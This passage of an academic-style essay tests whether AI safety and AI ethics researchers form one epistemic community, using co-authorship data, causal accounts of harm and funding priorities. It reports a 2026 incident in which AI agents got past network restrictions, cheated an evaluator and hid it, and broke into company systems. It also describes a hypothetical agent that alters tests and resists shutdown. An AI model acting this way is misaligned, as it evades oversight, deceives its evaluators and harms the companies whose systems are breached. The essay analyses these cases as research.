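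These figures are rough and contain both overcounts and omissions. The 500 non-technical staff include people at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which belong at least as much to AI ethics as to AI safety. The total also counts 25 posts at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which works mostly on other subjects. The figures omit many academics who study safety in ordinary university departments.

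The LessWrong post suggests that this last group is large. It checked the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found one in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to account for the 2026 papers without links. A list that relied on employers would therefore omit most of the people now publishing safety research at the big conferences.

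FAccT's reviewer numbers give a partial idea of how many ethics researchers there are. In 2026 the conference had 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, and the organisers had hoped for more. These figures count only volunteers, including some whose main field is something else.

The remaining option is to ask researchers how they describe their own field. This would include people with few publications or unusual employers, but the labels carry associations. Some critics on the ethics side reject the term "AI safety", and some academics who work on robustness or oversight never use it. Other labels are too vague to help. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, and the label fits both a specialist in privacy law and someone who studies treaties on superintelligence. People also tend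 to choose a label partly for the views that go with it, so self-description is the most likely of all these tests to select people by their beliefs.

### What co-authorship shows

If safety and ethics researchers are really separate groups, they should mostly write papers with members of their own group. Roytburg and Miller mapped the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

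The overall figure is higher than either group's own figure because each link between the groups counts against both groups' figures but only once against the overall figure. Working back from the percentages gives about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the groups. For safety researchers, 277 of 377 links stay within the group, or 73.5%, and for ethics researchers, 214 of 314 do, or 68.2%. Overall, 491 of 591 links stay within a group, or 83.1%.

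If authors had paired up at random, about half the links would have stayed inside a group, so 83.1% is evidence of a real divide. But Roytburg and Miller also describe these links as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which their own scoring rule makes impossible for links between the groups. Every paper in the collection contains at least one safety or ethics term. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, any safety term in it would make the ethics author mixed, and any ethics term would make the safety author mixed. All the links between the groups must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they do not explain how.

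Another problem is that the labels come from the same papers as the links, which guarantees some homophily. If five people write two safety papers together and nothing else, they all get the same score, and their ten links all fall inside safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels among the authors, but shuffling also removes this guaranteed agreement. The comparison therefore makes the divide look larger than it would if the labels had come from somewhere else, such as the authors' academic training.

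They also measured how easily a chain of co-authors connects two people. If Ann has written with Bob and Bob with Carol, Ann and Carol are two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9% of the pairs with one member in each group were connected, against the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect with random labels. The gap is smaller than it looks, because pairs within the same group also fell short of 21.5%, averaging 19.3%. That average hides a large difference:

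| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers form a fairly dense network, while ethics researchers are scattered, perhaps because they come from many disciplines. By seven steps, there is no longer a statistically significant difference in how likely pairs within a group and pairs across groups are to be connected. The data fit one dense group with a looser group around it at least as well as they fit two closed groups.

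### Whether a few people hold the groups together

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. Removing the 100 authors with the most co-authors reduces that share to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of extreme fragility.

Roytburg and Miller's own comparisons weaken this considerably. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, as in most sciences. Only about five percentage points relate to safety and ethics. When they rearranged the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same, the figure fell to 38.3%, so the network is more centralised than the number of co-authors each person has would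 explain. But this centralisation is a property of the whole network and does not show that the border between the fields is especially fragile.

The drop to zero means even less, because it also happens in both randomised networks. One per cent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them, and they can no longer carry any paths.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that "5% of papers" account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In the results, the figure is 88.1%, for the top 5% of authors (about 228 people), and there is no matching figure for papers. The abstract published in July 2026 still has "papers", so anyone quoting it would need to correct this. With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors account for 86.4%, almost the same share.

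The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that well-connected people seem to work across the divide more than others. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. A second map, which links papers that share an author, also shows more mixing. Only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to ethics papers.

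None of this is direct evidence of agreement. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, but they measured collaboration and did not ask researchers what they believed. Researchers can share a view of what causes a harm without ever having met, or write a paper together and agree on little outside it. Co-authorship is useful mainly as evidence of professional ties, which Cross considers important to an epistemic community.

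### Who the connecting authors are

Roytburg and Miller do not name the authors who connect the fields. They rank people by their connections, so the top 1% are probably senior researchers who run large groups or join many projects. Some of them may have no special interest in bringing the fields together.

*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, gives some idea of who connects researchers within AI safety. The students mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. The students chose the papers by hand because they feared that keywords would distort the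 results. Commenters replied that 200 papers were too few and reflected what the safety community already regarded as its canon. Most ethics researchers would not have been on the map for the same reason, so it provides little information about them.

Some researchers have worked with both groups. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Roytburg and Miller cite but which is not in their collection, lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Stephen Casper as authors. All three are well known for work on AI safety. It also lists Deborah Raji, who wrote about the Uber and Watson failures with Dobbe, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for work on fairness and for his scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe.

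A shared byline on a report of that size is weak evidence of collaboration. If every pair of authors counts equally, a report with more than 90 authors creates over 4,000 links, many of them between people who may never have discussed the text. The PhD students reduced this problem by weighting each link by 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors. A link from a two-author paper such as Raji and Dobbe's would then count as 1, and a link from the report would count as about 0.1.

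A political scientist who has to place someone like Raji or Casper could put Roytburg and Miller's mixed authors in a third group, then test for agreement once with that group and once without it. If the safety researchers agree with one another only when the mixed authors are left out, the finding depends on that exclusion, and the political scientist should tell readers so.

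## Testing for shared beliefs about what causes harm

Haas's second criterion is shared causal beliefs. People can write papers together without agreeing on much, so a political scientist also has to compare what the two groups believe. One way is to write out each group's typical account of AI harm as a chain of steps, each making the next more likely, and see which links the other group accepts.

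### Two accounts of how AI causes harm

Safety researchers usually describe something like this:

1. Capability growth: companies build systems that can do more, and let them work for longer with less supervision.
2. Misspecified goals: training rewards something slightly different from what the developers want, because nobody can write down everything that matters.
3. Failing oversight: the systems' work becomes too fast or too difficult for people to check, and training may favour systems that hide what a checker would penalise.
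4. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the systems.

A company might, for example, reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the code or by altering the tests, and if nobody reads its work, training reinforces whichever is easier. A weak agent that alters the tests produces a bad program, but a much more capable one with access to the company's servers could make similar changes where nobody looks. It might also resist being switched off, since it could then no longer earn the reward.

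Ethics researchers usually start with the companies:

1. Concentrated power: a few firms have the money, data and computers to build the largest systems, so they decide what to build and for whom.
2. Extractive data and labour practices: the firms collect text, images and personal information without consent, and pay people badly to label it.
3. Deployment without accountability: employers, police forces and government agencies use the systems on people who cannot find out how a decision came about or appeal against it.
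4. Unequal harm: the errors fall mostly on people who already have little power.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, describes part of this chain in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She says that the internet, which AI models learn from, "represents hegemonic views", and that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". A benefits office that buys a program to detect fraud might have a similar problem. If past investigators concentrated on poor neighbourhoods, their records will lead the program to flag more people there. Investigating those people uncovers more fraud in the same places, and the results become training data for the next version. Someone who wrongly loses their benefits may never learn why, because the supplier keeps its method secret and the office blames the program.

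The ethics chain doesn't require a powerful system. The fraud detector does harm partly because it is inaccurate, and a simple statistical formula could do the same harm. The safety chain becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

Both chains are simplifications, and many researchers accept parts of each. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the public debate as a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

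### The links that both groups accept

Competitive pressure belongs in both causal chains. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists it, along with limited accountability, among the root causes that both groups want to address. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival has less time to test for hidden goals or racial bias.

The groups disagree about how much competition excuses developers' choices. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers think developers have a great deal of control over how their technology affects people, while safety researchers are more inclined to think that markets and geopolitics limit that control. A safety researcher might say that a company that slowed down alone would be overtaken, whereas an ethics researcher is more likely to say that the company chose to hurry.

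Both groups also think that opacity makes harm worse, because people cannot easily correct a system they don't understand. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly treat explanations as a way to hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety papers treat them as a way to prevent the failure.

Weak governance is the third shared link, with a similar difference in emphasis. Ethics papers mainly discuss governance as a way to assign liability, while safety papers often discuss it as a way to keep systems technically reliable from development through use.

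### The links that one group rejects

Many ethics researchers think the later steps of the safety chain are false or too unlikely to matter, but safety researchers seldom deny that skewed data produces biased decisions or that the poor suffer most from them. Their complaint, as Bristow and colleagues report it, is that work on such harms might be unimportant, like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

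Safety researchers are more likely to dispute the first step of the ethics chain, that harm starts with concentrated power, because they think a small, well-meaning laboratory could also lose control of a system. The division isn't clean, though, since some safety papers study how AI might help a small group carry out a coup.

Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. They say that safety researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This difference would explain several other disagreements. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10% will naturally support more drastic regulation than someone who puts it at one in a million, and may find it hard to believe that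 the other is arguing in good faith.

This is plausible, but Bristow and colleagues support it with published arguments and did not survey researchers. The two positions, as they state them, are also compatible, because a person could believe that uncontrollable agents will eventually be possible but are very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about timing. Measuring the disagreement would require a survey that gives both groups the same date and the same definition of losing control.

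### Comparing 3,550 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the most detailed comparison of what the two fields study. Their collection, completed in July 2025, contains 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

They first used software to find words and topics that often occurred together. Over three rounds, they used the results to draw up a list of specific risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two researchers then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three risks from the list for its own field. The same person also sorted the papers using both lists together, which made it possible to find, for example, an ethics paper about a "safety" risk. To reduce bias, the annotator saw the papers in random order, with the risks shuffled each time.

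Shuffling prevents some mistakes, such as picking whatever is at the top of the list, but it can't show whether a second person would have made the same choices. An abstract about a chatbot that gives users the answers they want to hear might count as sycophancy, misplaced trust or a badly chosen training target. With a single annotator, there is no measure of how often such judgements would differ, so small differences between categories mean little, though large ones are more believable.

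Some risks appeared almost entirely in one collection:

| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers |
|---|---|
| Conflicts between people's differing values | Outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signal |
| Unequal effects of climate and environmental damage | Agents taking unsafe actions while exploring |
| Gaps between actual and perceived fairness | Mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model pursues an objective of its own |
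| Management of workers by algorithm | Agents that repeatedly improve themselves |
| No means of challenging an automated decision | Models that fail because they fit their training data too closely |
| Data collection without consent | Collusion between AI agents |
| | Written reasoning that does not match how a model reached its answer |

The left-hand column fits the middle and end of the ethics chain fairly well, and several entries in the right-hand column fit the safety chain. But researchers who don't mention a risk may still believe in it. An ethics researcher may ignore mesa-optimisation because it sounds like fantasy, or because other people are already working on it. The annotator recorded each paper's topic, and an abstract often doesn't show what its author thinks is the main cause of harm.

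Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems that people cannot interpret or explain
- wrong assumptions about what a system needs to do or is able to do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- inadequate governance
- lack of transparency about data
- changes between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use
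- malicious use

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list opacity and weak governance but not competitive pressure, so the evidence that both groups think competitive pressure causes harm comes from elsewhere. The overlap on wrong assumptions is more surprising, because it is close to the safety researchers' concern with misspecified goals. Among the ethics risks, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list systems with the wrong values built in and agents whose narrow pursuit of a target has side effects, which would include the robot that knocks over a vase.

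But safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions about the topics they share. When the data changes, safety researchers tend to ask whether the system still works, and ethics researchers whether it still treats groups fairly. A hospital's diagnostic program could keep the same overall accuracy after moving to a new city while becoming less accurate for one ethnic group and more accurate for another. Researchers would find this problem only if they compared the program's accuracy across groups.

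Over the years, safety papers have also become more similar to the average ethics paper, but the reverse has not happened. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by turning each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens.

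This could have happened without safety researchers adopting the ethics view. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Some safety researchers may also have changed subject. A researcher who once studied simulated robots and now studies chatbots will use more of the words that ethics researchers use about chatbots, such as "users", "harmful" and "bias", even if their beliefs about what causes harm haven't changed.

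The study is good evidence that the fields share problems, which is all Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim. They deliberately set aside disagreements about the nature of AI and about political and moral philosophy. Those disagreements are among the most important for testing whether the fields share beliefs about what causes harm.

### Accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh also tried to connect the two causal accounts directly in an earlier solo paper, which distinguished two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the decisive route, a system far more capable than people takes over, more or less suddenly. In the accumulative route, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions and reinforce one another until society collapses under a shock it would otherwise have survived.

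Some invented numbers show why small changes could matter. If a country faces ten serious crises in a century and has a 99% chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If distrust and disruption reduce its chance of surviving each crisis to 90%, its chance of surviving all ten falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This drop doesn't require any single harm to destroy the country, or anyone to lose control of a superintelligence.

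This gives ethics researchers a reason to regard existential risk as part of their subject, and safety researchers a reason to care about present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask, without answering, whether today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control could be treated as points on one continuum, along which people gradually lose power over their lives.

As a joint account, it has two weaknesses. The first is that it doesn't depend on the causal links that the groups dispute. A safety researcher can accept that institutions might slowly decay and still think a misaligned system is the greater danger. An ethics researcher can accept it too, without thinking disaster from a misaligned system is any more likely. They would then agree on a third route to disaster but disagree about misaligned systems as much as before.

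The second weakness is that many of the harms ethics researchers study may not accumulate in the way the account requires. Widespread manipulation of voters could plausibly make a government worse at handling the next crisis. A face-recognition error that puts an innocent person in jail is a grave wrong, but it is hard to see how it would contribute to the collapse of civilisation. Ethics researchers might reasonably object to an account in which such a wrong counts only if it contributes to something larger. The account also depends on harms building up faster than societies repair them, which was only an assumption behind the invented numbers above.

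Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that accumulative systemic risks were among the most frequent specific risks in one of their broad safety categories, lack of monitoring. This suggests that safety researchers also take routes other than the decisive one seriously, but the support is modest because Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative idea, also helped write the categories.

### The breach of Hugging Face

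In 2026 the two groups had a real event to explain. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

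The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the breach in September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three ingredients of a loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: an AI system had the wrong goal, was able to pursue it, and operated somewhere that let it do so. The panel said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

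Safety researchers could fit this into their chain fairly easily. David Krueger said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that such incidents were to be expected, given how little developers understand their systems and "how primitive our techniques are for controlling it".

Several ethics researchers explained the same event through their own beliefs about what causes harm. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical puzzle. They argued that the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. They wanted the panel to ask who had built and deployed the system, and what incentive that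 company had to secure it properly.

Tucker and colleagues' explanation is closer to the safety account than they admit. A safety researcher would call a system that reaches its target by a harmful shortcut a standard example of a misspecified goal. The agents also got around restrictions that OpenAI had built, so they didn't do everything OpenAI had built them to do. Tucker and colleagues more or less accept the mechanism but reject the name "misalignment" because they think it moves the blame from the company to the model.

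Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for describing agents as if they had human minds. The panel states in its brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the good of the group. Tucker and colleagues are right that this goes beyond the disclaimer. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, given its training and instructions, and doesn't reveal intentions. Some safety researchers have a related worry, which is why mismatched written reasoning appears among the safety-only risks above. But a program that reliably finds its way around restrictions is a problem for whoever runs the network, whether or not it intends anything.

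Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, takes a position between the two, and a safety researcher could accept nearly all of it. Singh objects that the phrase "going rogue" presents the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. But he also attributes the breach partly to the agents' freedom. Developers train agents to persist with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had left these agents considerable freedom to choose their methods, which Singh and a co-author call "delegated discretion". The agents used that freedom to extend their access.

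Gebru's response was the furthest from the safety account. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that technology leaders were presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to regulate themselves so that they could escape liability under existing law. A month later, in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she described talk of existential risk as a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that he thinks the executives sincerely fear losing control. The executives' motives don't determine whether the systems are dangerous, but the breach is evidence against treating the danger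 as mostly hype. Breaking into two companies' systems without step-by-step direction takes real ability, however unreliable the agents may be at other things.

Ethics researchers are not the only people who blame the company. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had done what it was asked, by cheating. The UN panel, in its disclaimer, also traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. This belief is therefore of little use for telling ethics researchers from safety researchers.

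The breach also produced some evidence of competitive pressure, which is a link in both chains. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Both chains predict something like this, though the executives may have been hurrying out of ordinary impatience rather than fear of rivals.

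Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether to emphasise management's decisions or the model's behaviour, and researchers who emphasise one can still accept that the harm required both. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) supports the ethics researchers' emphasis on management with a practical argument that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. That is a good reason for a prosecutor to focus on managers, but not for an engineer to stop studying the model.

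Both groups can agree that competent security would probably have prevented this incident, but they disagree about causes when it comes to preventing a worse one. The panel doubts that today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand and plan around them. Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

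Whether liability would also be enough to prevent the harm depends partly on how large the harm could be. The panel notes that some losses may be too big for a single firm to cover. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay more than it has, so the fear of being sued gives it no more reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. Someone who thinks a disaster on that scale is practically impossible can ignore this problem. Bristow and colleagues' suggestion therefore holds up fairly well after the events of 2026. Even where the groups largely agree about what happened, they still differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is.

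Nobody can tell from these responses how many researchers changed their minds. People who write opinion pieces or give interviews probably have stronger views than their colleagues, and a few of them cannot represent the hundreds who publish at FAccT.

### Causal beliefs under each definition

The table below shows which beliefs a scholar could reasonably attribute to the field with and without ethics researchers. It relies on papers and public statements, so it describes typical views. The entry on catastrophic harm needs particular caution. Safety researchers are by definition people who work on preventing such harm, so we would expect them to believe it is possible. Their agreement about how it might happen is more informative.

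If the community includes ethics researchers, the beliefs its members still share explain fairly well why companies release systems that they have not properly checked, but not which failures would be worst or whether ordinary security and liability could prevent them. The community therefore meets Haas's second criterion if its subject is the conduct of AI companies, but not if its subject is loss of control.

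| Causal belief | Ethics researchers left out | Ethics researchers included |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure leads companies to neglect testing and security | Shared | Shared |
| Opacity makes faults harder to find and correct | Shared | Shared |
| Weak governance allows harm to continue | Shared | Shared |
| Badly chosen targets lead systems to take harmful shortcuts | Shared | Largely shared, but some reject the term "misalignment" |
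| Systems become harder to control as they become more capable | Shared | Disputed |
| Loss of control could cause a catastrophe | Shared, mostly because of how the group was chosen | Disputed |
| Skewed data and unaccountable use produce unequal harm | Seldom denied, but not central | Seldom denied, but central only for ethics researchers |
| Concentrated corporate power is where the harm starts | Not shared | Disputed |
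| Smaller harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe | Held by some | Held by some |

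## Testing for shared values and standards of evidence

People who disagree about causes can still want the same outcome and trust the same kinds of evidence, so Haas's criteria on values and on standards of validity each need their own test.

### The greatest number and the worst off

Safety researchers often start from how many people a catastrophe would affect, and the longtermists among them also count people not yet born. Ethics researchers more often give priority to people whom society already treats badly. Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, sums up their objection in the question "safety for whom?" Wang worries that presenting humanity as a single possible victim of extinction hides the harm that AI systems in normal use do to particular groups.

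In September 2026 these priorities led to two very different calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, launched Project Tailwind for people who want to start safety organisations. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The next day, Humanity AI (2026), an initiative of ten philanthropies, offered $10 million for community-led projects, which its *Open Call for Proposals* defines as projects in which the people most affected by the technology set the goals and do the work. A union that wanted to help warehouse workers challenge automated schedules could apply to Humanity AI, but Project Tailwind would probably filter out its proposal.

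A hypothetical funding decision shows how far these values conflict. A foundation must choose between two applicants for $10 million. A laboratory can lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and a legal clinic can restore benefits to 20,000 poor families after a faulty program cut them off. With 8 billion people alive, the laboratory would save 8,000 lives on average, or 108,000 if the foundation also counts 100 billion future people. Someone who counts future people would fund the laboratory, while someone who puts the worst off first could reasonably choose the clinic.

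The conflict disappears if the laboratory's effect on the chance of extinction is large or small enough. If the laboratory could lower that chance by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 people now alive, many of them poor, and few people would still prefer the clinic. If it could lower the chance by only one in a trillion, it would save about a tenth of a life even with future people included, and a longtermist should fund the clinic. People with the two sets of values would choose differently only between these extremes, so some of the apparent moral disagreement is the dispute over how likely loss of control is.

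Many people don't fit the stereotype of their group. A safety researcher who expects a catastrophe within five years can worry about it without any special concern for future generations, because it would kill people who are alive now. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the safety community study described below, said in Overthink's *Episode 101* that some people she interviewed were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. By default, Coefficient Giving gives its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which mainly helps very poor people.

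Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement that AI safety grew out of, working largely on AI safety. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres described a shift in focus toward AI ethics and social justice. Some ethics researchers also worry about humanity as a whole. Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Maarten Sap, who is known for work on racial bias in hate-speech detection.

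Whether the groups share values depends on how precisely a scholar states them. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped start, wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Nearly everyone in both groups could agree with that, but so could most AI companies. A value stated that broadly wouldn't help the foundation choose between the laboratory and the clinic.

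Safety researchers don't all share a moral theory either. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 63.9% of LessWrong members embrace consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Haas asks only for principled beliefs that give members a reason to act. The arms-control experts whom Adler studied were divided into factions, but their ideas still ended up in the 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles. By Haas's standard, a group that wants to prevent harm from AI but disagrees about whom to help first could probably pass the test for shared values.

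### Ahmed and colleagues' study of AI safety

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community decides what to believe. They describe an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This covers the two criteria at issue here, but not Haas's criteria of shared causal beliefs and a common policy project.

The study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that the aim was to see how sudden wealth would affect a small, tight-knit community. The team started with the fund's grants to find out who worked on AI safety. They also examined 80,000 Hours, a careers website linked to effective altruism. Princeton CITP also describes a related project on the daily work of alignment researchers.

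Ahmed and colleagues concentrate on four sites where the community forms and spreads its ideas:

1. Career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours rates problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and lists jobs that might help with them. On LessWrong, moderators check newcomers' first contributions and readers vote posts up or down. The AI Alignment Forum is stricter. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join, because authors must first win the trust of existing members.
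2. Forecasting. People estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster.
3. Safety research. Researchers often share results on the forums, where others build on them within days.
4. Prize competitions. A funder sets a question and pays for the best answers. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited essays that might change its views on AI timelines and catastrophic risk, and received 135.

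Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another and sustain a single community. A student might read Bostrom in a campus group, find a job through 80,000 Hours, post an idea on a forum, and win a prize from a funder who reads the same forum. At each step, the people judging the student's work already take the community's main ideas seriously.

Prizes remain popular. OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that funders who pay after the work is done pay only for work that turned out to be valuable. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

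The study explains well how people and ideas circulate, but it is weaker evidence that all safety researchers belong to one community. A search that starts with one fund's grants and one careers site will mostly find people who already have ties to each other. Even some of the fund's grantees were computer science professors who, according to Ahmed, treated the money as an ordinary grant. In the LessWrong count of conference papers, most of the 2026 safety papers had no visible link to a safety organisation, so the community Ahmed and colleagues described may now produce a smaller share of the research. The 2023 contest also rewarded people for challenging the funder's views, which is evidence against a completely closed community.

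### How each field persuades its members

Safety researchers often have to study events that have not happened. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes how they make speculative risks tangible through experiments such as stress tests and existence proofs. An existence proof is a single case that shows something is possible. For example, an experiment in which one model hides a skill from its testers shows that models can do this, but not how often they do.

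FAccT researchers more often start with people a system has affected. An auditor might send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the results. Other researchers document particular cases or do fieldwork. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, for example, examines the algorithms that help decide who receives welfare or housing, and traces much of the trouble to the institutions that use them. FAccT papers also have to pass peer review.

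Many ethics researchers also want affected people to take part in the research. Nerlich (2025), in *Participation at the core*, discusses the sociologist Alondra Nelson's proposal to make community engagement central to AI governance, following a model from genomics. This interest in participation partly reflects the difference in values, because researchers can interview people who lost their benefits about what went wrong, but not future generations.

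Members of an epistemic community can use different methods as long as they judge the results by the same criteria, but the two groups have serious complaints about each other's evidence.

### Speculation and peer review

Ahmed told Overthink that much safety research appears on forums without peer review. Ahmed added that the community defines AI safety so loosely that it is hard to point to measurable signs that systems have become safer. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the study's journal issue, called the ideology behind the field "ungrounded in science" in the interview with Hendrix.

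Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewing in computer science is also unpaid and often poor, and some overworked academics hand the job to ChatGPT.

Speed is a good reason to post a result before review, but not to skip review. David Krueger has listed reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The second reason supports the critics, because close colleagues are likely to share blind spots.

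Ethics researchers have a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled elsewhere because reviewers disliked their criticism of the computing community. That may be true, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to find a paper's mistakes.

### Present systems and formal tests

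Critics from AI safety object that ethics evidence concerns present systems and is hard to formalise. The first objection is partly right, since the error rate of a face-recognition program from 2019 is a poor guide to a model from 2026. But evidence about organisations stays relevant longer, as the similar reports of neglected monitoring at Uber and OpenAI suggest.

The complaint about formalising is weaker, because ethics researchers have formalised a good deal, and the mathematics shows why a formula isn't always enough. Suppose a lender's program predicts which applicants will default on a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would.

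| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the program refuses | 50 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters the program catches | 80% | 80% |
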